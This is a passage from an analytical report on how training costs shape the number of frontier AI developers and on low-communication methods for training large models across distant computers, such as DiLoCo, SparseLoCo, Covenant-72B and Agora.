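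But customers pay for completed work, and a small difference in accuracy can matter a lot over a long task. If one mistake ruins a 100-step task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of such tasks, while a model that is right 98% of the time completes 13%. The value of a model can therefore rise much faster than its loss falls.

This affects how many firms Sutton's model allows. If customers' willingness to pay is inversely proportional to the avoidable loss, β is about 6.7 and the model allows five developers. If it is inversely proportional to the cube of the loss, β is about 2.2 and the model allows two. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, and the model is too simple to forecast the number of developers. But it shows that the scaling laws alone don't determine that number.

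Grogan thinks that diminishing returns had already made scale a poor defense against competitors by early 2026. He points out that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, up from around 70% for GPT-3. This jump was smaller than the previous one, he notes, but cost more than ten times as much to train. However, percentage points are misleading near the top of a test. The share of wrong answers fell by more than half, from about 30% to 13.6%. Models have also kept improving, contrary to his claim of a "technical ceiling".

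His better argument is that the largest pre-training run does not always produce the best model. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5 and improved it through later stages of training. But reinforcement learning and experiments are fixed costs too, so this changes what developers spend money on more than whether they need a lot of it.

### What staying at the frontier costs

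Epoch AI's 2024 study found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4 times each year since 2016. If that trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A chart that Dror Poleg maintains from Epoch AI's data shows that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. At that rate, costs doubled every year, somewhat slower than the earlier trend. The run also cost far less than the $5–10 billion that Dario Amodei predicted in April 2024 for 2025–2026, according to Grogan, although developers disclose so little that the estimates could be missing expensive runs.

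The final run is only a small part of the fixed cost. A developer first tests ideas at smaller scales, generates data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, which had to disclose their spending when they went public. The last column of the table is calculated by multiplying the paper's figures.

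| Developer | Period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

These figures support both sides. OpenAI's fixed cost was about ten times the cost of its final runs, which makes the barrier to entry higher. But OpenAI spent most of that money finding out what works, and a follower may be able to learn that from publications, rumors or the leader's models. If so, followers should spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

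The distinction also weakens a well-known counterexample. Grogan compares the cost of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, with Amodei's billions and finds R1 about a thousand times cheaper. His figure of just under $6 million is DeepSeek's estimate for the final training of the model underneath R1, and it leaves out earlier research and experiments. It shows that an efficient final run can be cheap, but not that a newcomer could have built R1 for $6 million.

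Anthropic's spending is a real-world comparison for the $10 billion in the example. Tom's Hardware estimates from the company's IPO filing that it spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, a rate of about $12 billion a year before salaries.

Korinek and Vipra were unsure whether investment requirements or profits would grow faster. At Anthropic, the money available to cover fixed costs (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) grew far faster for a while. It rose from $0.14 billion in the first half of 2025 to $13.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while compute for research and other internal work rose about fivefold. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, but still had an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year.

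The third quarter was less favorable because spending on compute grew faster than revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion. Compute spending rose roughly 75% to nearly $10 billion, judging by the figure in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* and the second-quarter spending that the filing implies. Some of this spending pays for serving customers, so the fixed cost may have grown less. Still, one good year doesn't establish that revenue will stay ahead of the cost of competing.

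### Entry, and where it happened

The best evidence against a strong version of the argument is the rapid rise in the number of developers. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, models from 16 developers ranked above the original GPT-4 in users' votes. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024.

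Most of these developers entered below the frontier. The original GPT-4 was 20 months old when Korinek and Vipra counted its successors, so their figure shows that many companies could catch up with an old model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic led the same ranking, so close together that the first would win only 57.7% of votes against the fourth. About a year later, Epoch AI's list of frontier developers with large compute budgets consisted of the same four and Meta. By May 2026, two of those five were trailing in important respects.

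The OECD also reports that the number of developers on the "AI Economic Frontier" rose from two to eight in three years. A developer is on this frontier if nobody offers a better model at the same price, so the eight include companies whose models are cheap but not the most capable. Developers displace one another on the frontier within months, which suggests strong competition, but the OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic.

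This pattern resembles what Sutton's model predicts. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023, and Anthropic alone earned more than five times that in the first half of 2026. The number of developers at the very top hardly changed, while the cost of being there rose steeply. But three years is a short time, and investors paid for much of the spending, so the market may be far from settled. There was also room for newcomers with enough money, since xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

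Falling prices are weaker evidence of an open market than they appear, because competition between three or four companies can lower prices, and so can better chips and algorithms. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had been falling five- to tenfold a year.

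### Are models becoming a commodity?

Some observers think competing on quality will stop being profitable. If models become a commodity, which buyers treat as interchangeable and choose by price, a developer gains little by outspending its rivals. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* lists the signs that worry investors: capabilities are converging, the price of a fixed level of capability has collapsed, and customers on third-party platforms can switch models with almost no effort.

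Buyers may also not need the best model. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) says that mid-tier models have 90% of the capability of the flagships at a sixth of the cost. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* cites Meta's Muse as a good product that runs on weaker models than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and quotes the chief executive of the software company SAP saying that his company doesn't always need the best model.

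Anthropic's margins are hard to explain if AI models have become a pure commodity. In the first half of 2026, the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Sellers of a commodity don't usually earn that much, although a shortage helped. Anthropic says demand exceeded the compute it had. According to Epoch AI, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Some of that difference is due to which markets they can sell in, but it would probably be smaller if buyers saw the models as interchangeable.

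Morningstar itself expects the leaders to escape commoditization because usage improves their products, they get discounts on compute, and they gain experience in training. It overstates their progress so far. It says Anthropic made an operating profit in both of the first two quarters of 2026, but the half-year loss in the filing implies a first-quarter loss of about $1.7 billion.

Even complete commoditization would not guarantee many developers. It would reduce the cost of staying in the market, but also the profits that cover it. Computer memory is close to a commodity, yet three companies make most of it because a competitive factory is so expensive. AI could also end up with only a few developers if the cost of training an adequate model stayed high. Many independent developers could survive only if that cost fell faster than their margins.

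### What a bust would do

A financial crash could reduce the number of developers even if training costs did not rise. In the break-even example, a fall in M from $100 billion to $50 billion would cut the maximum from ten developers to five. Ferguson writes in *Jensen Huang and the Great Man Theory of AI* that investors were already nervous in late November 2026, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was 18% below its high.

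In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026) warns that unless regulators act first, dominant companies could absorb their rivals in an AI crash, as happened with the American railroads. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar (2025) describes how financiers such as J. P. Morgan reorganized and combined bankrupt railroads after the panic of 1873. By the early 1900s, seven groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track.

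The railroads at least left behind tracks that stayed useful for decades and benefited farmers and manufacturers no matter who owned them. AI chips become obsolete much sooner, so Kshirsagar doubts that a crash would leave newcomers a stock of cheap, useful computing capacity. He sees more hope in openly released models, which would remain available even if the companies that made them went bankrupt.

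The largest companies are well placed to be the buyers. The AI Now Institute argues that they can absorb short-term losses that would put smaller firms out of business. Some have also, in effect, taken over rivals without formally buying them. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models helped bring about these deals.

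The railroad comparison has limits. A second line between two towns rarely made sense, so the owner of the first had a lasting local monopoly. An AI developer has no such territory and has to keep paying for new models. The short life of chips that worries Kshirsagar also means that an incumbent's hardware loses its value within years, so a crash that cut the price of new chips would help anyone who still had cash. That might include some independent developers, such as Anthropic, which by Mowshowitz's account had $131 billion on hand but had promised its suppliers several times that amount. A bust would probably remove the weaker developers first. Whether the cloud companies absorbed the stronger ones would depend on how long the bust lasted and what regulators allowed.

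### One firm, a few or many

The cost structure doesn't currently leave room for only one firm. Anthropic covered its operating costs for a quarter while using less compute than OpenAI, so OpenAI's greater scale didn't make its smaller rival unprofitable. For one firm to take the whole market, the advantages of size would have to be combined with some form of tipping, most likely from AI that improves its own successors. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it builds such AI. If he is right, at least one leading developer doesn't think its present advantages are enough.

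General models at the frontier will most likely come from only a few developers as long as each has to pay for its own research out of sales. A larger market won't necessarily change that, because the companies can spend the extra money on outdoing each other. The number of developers depends mainly on how much more customers will pay for a better model.

Costs are not a major obstacle to having many developers behind the leaders. Z.ai's research compute cost about a fiftieth of what Anthropic's now costs per year. Even a niche that earned $1 billion a year above running costs could cover research compute for four companies like Z.ai, though they would also have to pay their staff. These developers rely partly on methods that the leaders pay to discover.

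The calculation limits the number of separate research efforts, not the number of organizations that can take part in each. If twenty companies, universities or governments contributed $500 million a year each, they could pay for a single $10 billion program and all keep copies of the weights. In the break-even formula they would count as one firm. They would still have to agree on what to build, and unless all their chips were in one place, they would have to train the model across several sites.

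## Can one large model be trained on computers that are far apart?

If twenty organizations train one model on chips in twenty places, their machines have to exchange data throughout the run. Ordinary training methods generate far more traffic than the internet can carry. Since 2023 researchers have cut that traffic by a factor of several thousand, and small groups have trained models with tens of billions of weights over the internet.

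### Why slow links stall ordinary training

In the usual method, called data parallelism, each machine holds a full copy of the model and works on a different portion of a batch of text. It computes a *gradient*, a list with one number per weight that shows how a small change to that weight would affect the loss. Before the next step, the machines must average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical.

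The gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, on home connections that upload 60 million bits per second (60 Mbps). At 32 bits per number, and counting both sending and receiving, one exchange takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days.

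DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 63 million tokens per batch, that is about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

Data centers avoid the problem with much faster links. In Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the others and has an 800 Gbps link to the rest of the cluster. Even the 800 Gbps link is about 13,000 times as fast as the home connection.

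Ordinary training is also vulnerable to failures, because one broken machine holds up all the others. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) recount in *Agora*. Meta could restart from a saved copy and swap in spare chips, but a volunteer's computer may go offline without warning and never return.

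The traffic in a data-parallel run is roughly

number of exchanges × numbers sent per exchange × bits per number.

Most remedies reduce one of these factors. Others send the data while the chips are computing, or divide the work so that machines don't need to exchange gradients for the whole model.

### Synchronizing less often

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. A DiLoCo *worker* can be one computer or a whole data center, as long as it can hold the full model. Worker r starts from the shared weights θ, trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, and ends up with the weights θᵣ. It then sends the difference, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, which researchers call a pseudo-gradient because it takes the place of the gradient. The R workers average their differences and update the shared weights:

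θ ← θ − α × (Δ₁ + … + Δ_R) / R,

where α sets the size of the update. DiLoCo also adds *momentum*, which carries part of the earlier updates over into the next one and keeps the direction steadier.

The DeepMind researchers found that workers could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small drop in performance. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, that would cut the time spent on exchanges from 5,000 years to ten years.

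This differs from ordinary training because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google later observed in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) that the workers' differences are almost at right angles to one another. The average of M such differences is only about 1/√M as long as each one, so with 16 workers the update shrinks to a quarter of its proper length. They corrected this by averaging the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 workers, this raised a small model's average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5.

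The start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 groups of eight H100s each trained separately for 100 steps at a time, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent seven or eight minutes exchanging updates at 8 bits per number. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute. So training over the internet doesn't seem to have made the model much worse.

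A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, removes most of the waiting. It divides the weights into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time while the chips keep training, so each worker receives the averages a few steps late.

### Sending less at each exchange

*Quantization* rounds each number to one of a few levels so that it takes fewer bits. Four bits allow 16 levels, and two bits allow four. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

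*Sparsification* sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Used alone, it loses information, because if a weight needs a small change in the same direction every round, that change may never be sent. *Error feedback* solves this by keeping whatever a worker didn't send and adding it to the next round's update.

SparseLoCo combines all of these with DiLoCo's long stretches of local training. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. Each worker r keeps a buffer eᵣ of unsent changes, and in every round it computes

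Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(β eᵣ + Δᵣ))

eᵣ ← β eᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ.

Top-k keeps the k largest numbers in each block and sets the others to zero, Q rounds the survivors to a few levels, and β, here 0.95, makes old leftovers fade slowly. The worker sends only sᵣ. All workers then make the same update:

θ ← θ − α × (s₁ + … + s_R) / R.

Suppose that one weight needs a change of 0.3 every round, but the worker sends only totals above 1. The weight's total is 0.3 in the first round, 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.585 in the second, 0.86 in the third, and 1.11 in the fourth, when the worker sends it. The buffer also stores rounding errors, because the worker subtracts the rounded number it sent. This helps explain why SparseLoCo works with 2-bit numbers. In the researchers' tests, 2 bits gave the same loss as 32, although 1 bit was far too few.

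Sarfi and colleagues argue that the method works because the buffer does the job of DiLoCo's momentum, since both accumulate past changes. To test this, they gave each worker its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of its entries after every exchange, much as SparseLoCo empties its buffer. The loss was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for normal DiLoCo and 2.868 without momentum.

With eight workers and 15 local steps, a model of 512 million weights reached a loss of 2.70 when the workers sent only the largest numbers in their updates, about 3% of the total. When they sent a random 3% instead, the loss was 2.98. DiLoCo, which sent all the numbers, reached 2.76, and ordinary training reached 2.69.

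### Covenant-72B

The start-up Covenant AI, where several of SparseLoCo's developers work, used the method to train a much larger model, with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). By the 6 × N × D rule, training took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but around a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model.

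The workers divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, since 2¹² = 4,096. A block therefore took

64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits,

which is about 146 times less. Workers also trained alone for 30 steps before each exchange. Compared with sending every gradient in full at every step, each worker therefore sent about 4,400 times less data.

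Each worker uploaded its own update of about 2 gigabytes and downloaded those of up to 19 others, or about 37 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues report that this exchange took 70 seconds on average after each 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1.

They also give speed limits of 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. At 500 Mbps, however, 37 gigabytes would take ten minutes. The limits probably applied to each of a worker's eight chips, in which case each worker needed over 4 Gbps, much more than most homes have. Downloads also grow with the number of workers. With a thousand workers, each would download about 2 terabytes per round, unless servers along the way added up the updates first.

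Anyone could join the run without the organizers' approval, but each worker was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data center chips. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with about 17 in an average round. They earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for contributing computing power.

Open participation creates an incentive to cheat, for example by copying someone else's update or sending random numbers. A program called a *validator* therefore measured the model's loss before and after applying a participant's update, both on a small sample of the data assigned to that participant and on a sample of other data. Training on the assigned data should reduce the loss more on that data, so the validator penalized participants whose updates showed the opposite pattern. It tested only some participants in each round but kept a running ranking.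 The system also scaled each update relative to the median size, so that nobody could dominate the average by sending a very large one.

These checks detect laziness and crude sabotage. A participant who does the assigned work but adds a subtle bias would be harder to catch, because their update would still lower the loss.

The following table gives the percentage of correct answers on seven standard tests. K2 is an openly documented model from the LLM360 project.

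| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 (10B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
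| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |

Covenant-72B was about as good as two older models of similar size trained on conventional clusters. Meta released one of them, LLaMA-2, in 2023. On MMLU, all three models scored about 20 points below GPT-4, which also came out in 2023, although GPT-4 was tested somewhat differently.

The comparison was also not controlled, since the models differed in data, training recipe and number of tokens. Lidin and colleagues suspect that differences in data and recipe explain the tests on which Covenant-72B did worse. Such differences could also explain the tests on which it did better, because developers had learned a lot about selecting training text since LLaMA-2. After further training for conversation, the results were again mixed. Covenant-72B solved 63.9% of a set of school math problems, compared with 79.0% for K2, but did better than K2 on harder math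 and at following instructions.

Another company, 0G Labs, disputes that this was the largest run of its kind. In a press release, it claims to have trained a 107-billion-weight model with China Mobile in July 2025 over 1 Gbps connections (0G Labs, 2026). It was then just starting a new run of the same model, and promised to publish weights and benchmark results from that run.

### Splitting the model itself

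SparseLoCo doesn't help someone whose computer is too small for the whole model. In *pipeline parallelism*, each machine holds only some of the model's layers. It receives the output of the previous layers, runs it through its own layers and passes the result on. After the last layer, the corrections travel back through the machines in reverse order.

The machines then exchange intermediate results instead of whole gradients, but they do so for every piece of text. In a model as wide as Covenant-72B, each token produces 8,192 numbers at every boundary between machines. At 16 bits per number, a passage of 2,048 tokens produces 268 million bits, which take about 4.5 seconds to send at 60 Mbps. Researchers at Pluralis, another start-up, restrict the intermediate results so that about a hundredth as many numbers can describe them. This cuts the transfer time to about 0.05 seconds.

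Larger models make pipelines more practical. If a model becomes twice as wide, each machine sends twice as many numbers per token but does four times as much computing, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time.

Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis tested the approach in a public run in 2026. Their system, Agora, divided a model with 8.6 billion weights into seven stages, with several machines working on each. If a machine failed, the system sent the text through another machine at the same stage. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained the model on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

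The final loss was close to that of a conventional reference run. Per unit of computing power, the network processed tokens at 63% of the rate of an H100 cluster. In separate tests on a smaller model, training got worse when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging, but recovered after the researchers removed the failing machines.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) goes further and gives each block of layers its own training goal, so that blocks don't have to wait for corrections from one another. A small text model trained this way reached a loss of 1.36, close to the conventional model's loss of about 1.32. That run used a single chip, so it supports the learning method but doesn't show that such a model can be trained over the internet.

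### Reinforcement learning over the internet

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because most of the machines don't compute gradients. They download the model, generate attempts at a task and send back the text. A long attempt is tens of kilobytes, while an update to a large model is gigabytes.

Machines still have to download the new weights after each update. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which takes about 17 minutes to download at 500 Mbps. In *asynchronous* reinforcement learning, machines keep their chips busy during the download by continuing to write attempts with an older version, often two to five updates behind.

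Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, starting from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and those writing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. The training program discarded any group of attempts that all received the same score, since such groups gave no information about what to change. The network therefore had to write more attempts per update, which suited its many loosely connected machines.

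As developers shift compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, more of their work can be done over slow network connections. However, Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, on a centralized cluster.

### Surviving failures

Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, makes distant clusters independent enough that one can fail without stopping the others. Each cluster, called a *learner*, trains its own copy of the model. The system divides the model's weights into 24 fragments, and at every step the learners send one fragment to a central program, the *syncer*, which runs on ordinary processors.

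The syncer can go ahead as soon as one learner has reported. It usually waits a little longer for others, as long as this doesn't delay any learner's training, and then averages what it has received. Learners that have processed more text count for more in the average. If a learner breaks down, the syncer leaves it out, and the learner later copies recent weights from a working learner.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated training runs in which each chip fails about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds. The table shows how much of the available computing time went into useful training. An *elastic* system is an ordinary training system that can continue with fewer chips after a short pause.

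| Simulated chips | Ordinary training | Elastic training | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

When 1.2 million chips are split evenly among eight learners, each learner has 150,000 chips and fails independently of the others. The 88% figure therefore matches the result for an elastic system of 150,000 chips.

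Google's summary, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with the 27% for ordinary training. The 58% for elastic training is a fairer comparison, since Google already had that method. The summary also reports that, in simulation, training across eight data centers required 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth instead of 198 Gbps. In real training runs with versions of Google's Gemma 4, average accuracy was 64.1% with the new method and 64.4% with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

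The researchers also trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four regions of the United States, over links of 2–5 Gbps. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization over the same distances. They call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth. The distant learners also trained about as fast as learners in a single data center, which is a more informative result.

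### What the savings cost

Low-communication training needs more compute to reach the same quality, and the penalty grows with the number of separate copies. Epoch AI calculates from a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues at Google that going from one worker to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty for N workers is

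1.5^(log₈ N).

This gives about 1.8 for 20 workers, 2.5 for 100 and 6 for 10,000. Nobody has tested the formula with anything like 10,000 workers.

The newer measurements by Sarfi and colleagues show that a better method reduces the penalty but doesn't eliminate it. They trained a model of 512 million weights with 50 local steps per round and obtained these losses:

| Workers | Ordinary training | DiLoCo | SparseLoCo, best setting |
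|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.69 | 2.81 | 2.78 |
| 16 | 2.69 | 2.87 | 2.80 |
| 32 | 2.69 | 2.93 | 2.88 |

Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law roughly converts differences in loss into differences in compute. If the unavoidable part of the loss is about 1.7, as they estimated on other data, 32 SparseLoCo workers needed about three times as much compute as ordinary training to reach the same loss, and 32 DiLoCo workers needed about four times as much. Epoch AI's formula predicts only twice as much.

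But the penalty seems to fall as models grow. With 16 workers and a model of 2 billion weights, the loss was 2.36 for SparseLoCo and 2.34 for ordinary training. By the same conversion, the penalty was about 1.2, compared with about 2 for the smaller model. Google's results also improved with longer training. After 26 billion tokens, a model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored 54.4 on text benchmarks, compared with 55.1 for an ordinary one. After 1.3 trillion tokens, it scored 64.9, compared with 64.5. These differences are small enough that some may be noise. Still, measurements on small, briefly trained models may overstate the penalty at the frontier.

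The number of copies matters more than the number of machines. If 10,000 machines formed pipelines of 100, they would hold only 100 copies, and the formula would give a penalty of 2.5 instead of 6. But pipelines also have inefficiencies, as Agora's 63% shows.

Nobody has tested the methods together at frontier scale. This is a stronger reason to doubt that distant computers could train a frontier model than the higher cost, which does not by itself show that a tightly linked cluster is required. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's network could have trained a model eight times as large by using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of them. Because a larger model also needs more data, the run would have used 64 times as much compute. Overlapping communication with computing would allow another factor of four.

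Together, these steps give about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 4. SparseLoCo compresses much more than this, so Epoch AI is plausibly right that bandwidth won't be the limit any time soon. Even so, independent owners might not be able to gather enough chips for such a run.

### Many sites, one owner

A company that can afford its own fiber-optic cables hardly needs these methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run that uses 10 gigawatts, more than utilities can easily supply in one place. The plan spreads the chips over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and connects the sites with 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable.

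The run would train a model with 72 trillion weights in about 100 days, using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times as much as was used to train Grok 4. It would use ordinary data parallelism and process each batch in about 5 seconds. To exchange a full set of gradients in under a quarter of a second, neighboring sites would need links of 6 million Gbps, 100 million times as fast as the home connection in the 5,000-year example. Signals would travel the length of the network in about 24 milliseconds, so distance itself would be a minor problem.

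The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would slow training by 5% at most. The added complexity and the permits for the cables might be harder to manage than the cost. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites until they can't get enough power for one.

Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to connect its large AI sites in different regions. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google has introduced a network design for AI workloads too large for one data center, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for similar networks.

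Low-communication methods would make this even easier. If Decoupled DiLoCo's simulated 236-fold or so reduction in communication held at this scale, the 23 sites would need links of about 25,000 Gbps, roughly an eighth of the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. Google could also use older chips and temporarily idle ones in the same run, and it would not need to check its own sites for cheating. The hardware would be far more spread out, but Google would still control the run and the weights.

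The methods may matter more to independent owners, who can't buy such cables and otherwise couldn't train together at all. But even when a run uses many people's machines, a few people can make the important decisions. In Covenant-72B, the participants supplied the chips, while the organizers chose the architecture and the data and changed the learning rate partway through. The validator selected which participants' updates were used, and all updates passed through one company's storage, Cloudflare's. Covenant AI released the weights under an open license, which gave others control over the finished model.

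In Agora, by contrast, no participant ever holds all the weights. Avraham and colleagues want to keep it that way so that the contributors own the model collectively and can earn money from it. This would prevent any one contributor from taking the model and selling it, but also from leaving with a copy after a disagreement. In the 2026 run, Pluralis operated the services that admitted new machines and saved copies of the model. Contributors to such a network therefore depend on whoever runs those services, unless they have a say in the rules.

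## Could independent owners gather enough computing power?

Independent owners may find it harder to gather enough machines to train a large model than to overcome slow connections, which are no longer the main obstacle. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs, such as Grok 4's, which used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

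### How fast the gap could close

Decentralized training started from almost nothing. Its largest runs grew 600,000-fold after 2020, or about 20-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, while frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If both rates continue, the gap shrinks by a factor of 20/5 = 4 each year, and a gap of size G closes after

t = ln(G) / ln(20/5)

years. For G = 1,000 this is 6.9/1.39, or about 5.0 years. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which would fit a gap of about 2,000.

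The result depends heavily on the two growth rates:

| Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to close a gap of 1,000 | Years to close a gap of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20× | 5× | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 20× | 3× | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 10× | 5× | 10.0 | 12.3 |
| 10× | 3× | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 5× | 5× | never | never |

Growth in decentralized training seems to have slowed, judging by the runs of 2026. Training compute rose eightfold from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B in about 16 months, a little under fivefold a year, which is about as fast as the frontier. Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model from the start-up Nous Research, had reached about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP by late 2025. Twentyfold growth over the following year would mean a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2026.

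Two other projects have models with more weights than Covenant-72B, but the number of weights doesn't show how much compute a run used, because a large model can be trained on very little text. One is the 107-billion-weight model that 0G Labs began retraining in March. Macrocosmosai's *Orion-100B* describes the other, and leaves mixed hardware and open participation for later stages of the project. A model with 100 billion weights, all in use for every token, would need about 10 trillion training tokens to be on the 20-fold trend, compared with the 1.1 trillion used for Covenant-72B.

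The gap probably widened in 2026. Developers rarely disclose their compute, but one more year of fivefold growth after Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, would bring the largest run to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as Covenant-72B used.

### How much compute could a network attract?

Growth can continue only while there are more chips to add. Epoch AI considered three indications of where growth might stop, beginning with the world's stock of AI chips. It counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents, while the largest data center had about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. One percent of the stock, running for 100 days at 30% of its peak 8-bit speed, could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than was needed to train Grok 4.

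But the hyperscalers own about 71% of that stock and have little reason to lend it. One percent of the total is about 3.4% of what everyone else owns, and much of what they own is already under contract. Epoch AI suggests that many chips could be idle for long periods. Since Anthropic can't get all the compute it wants, the idle chips are more likely to be old or scattered than in large modern clusters.

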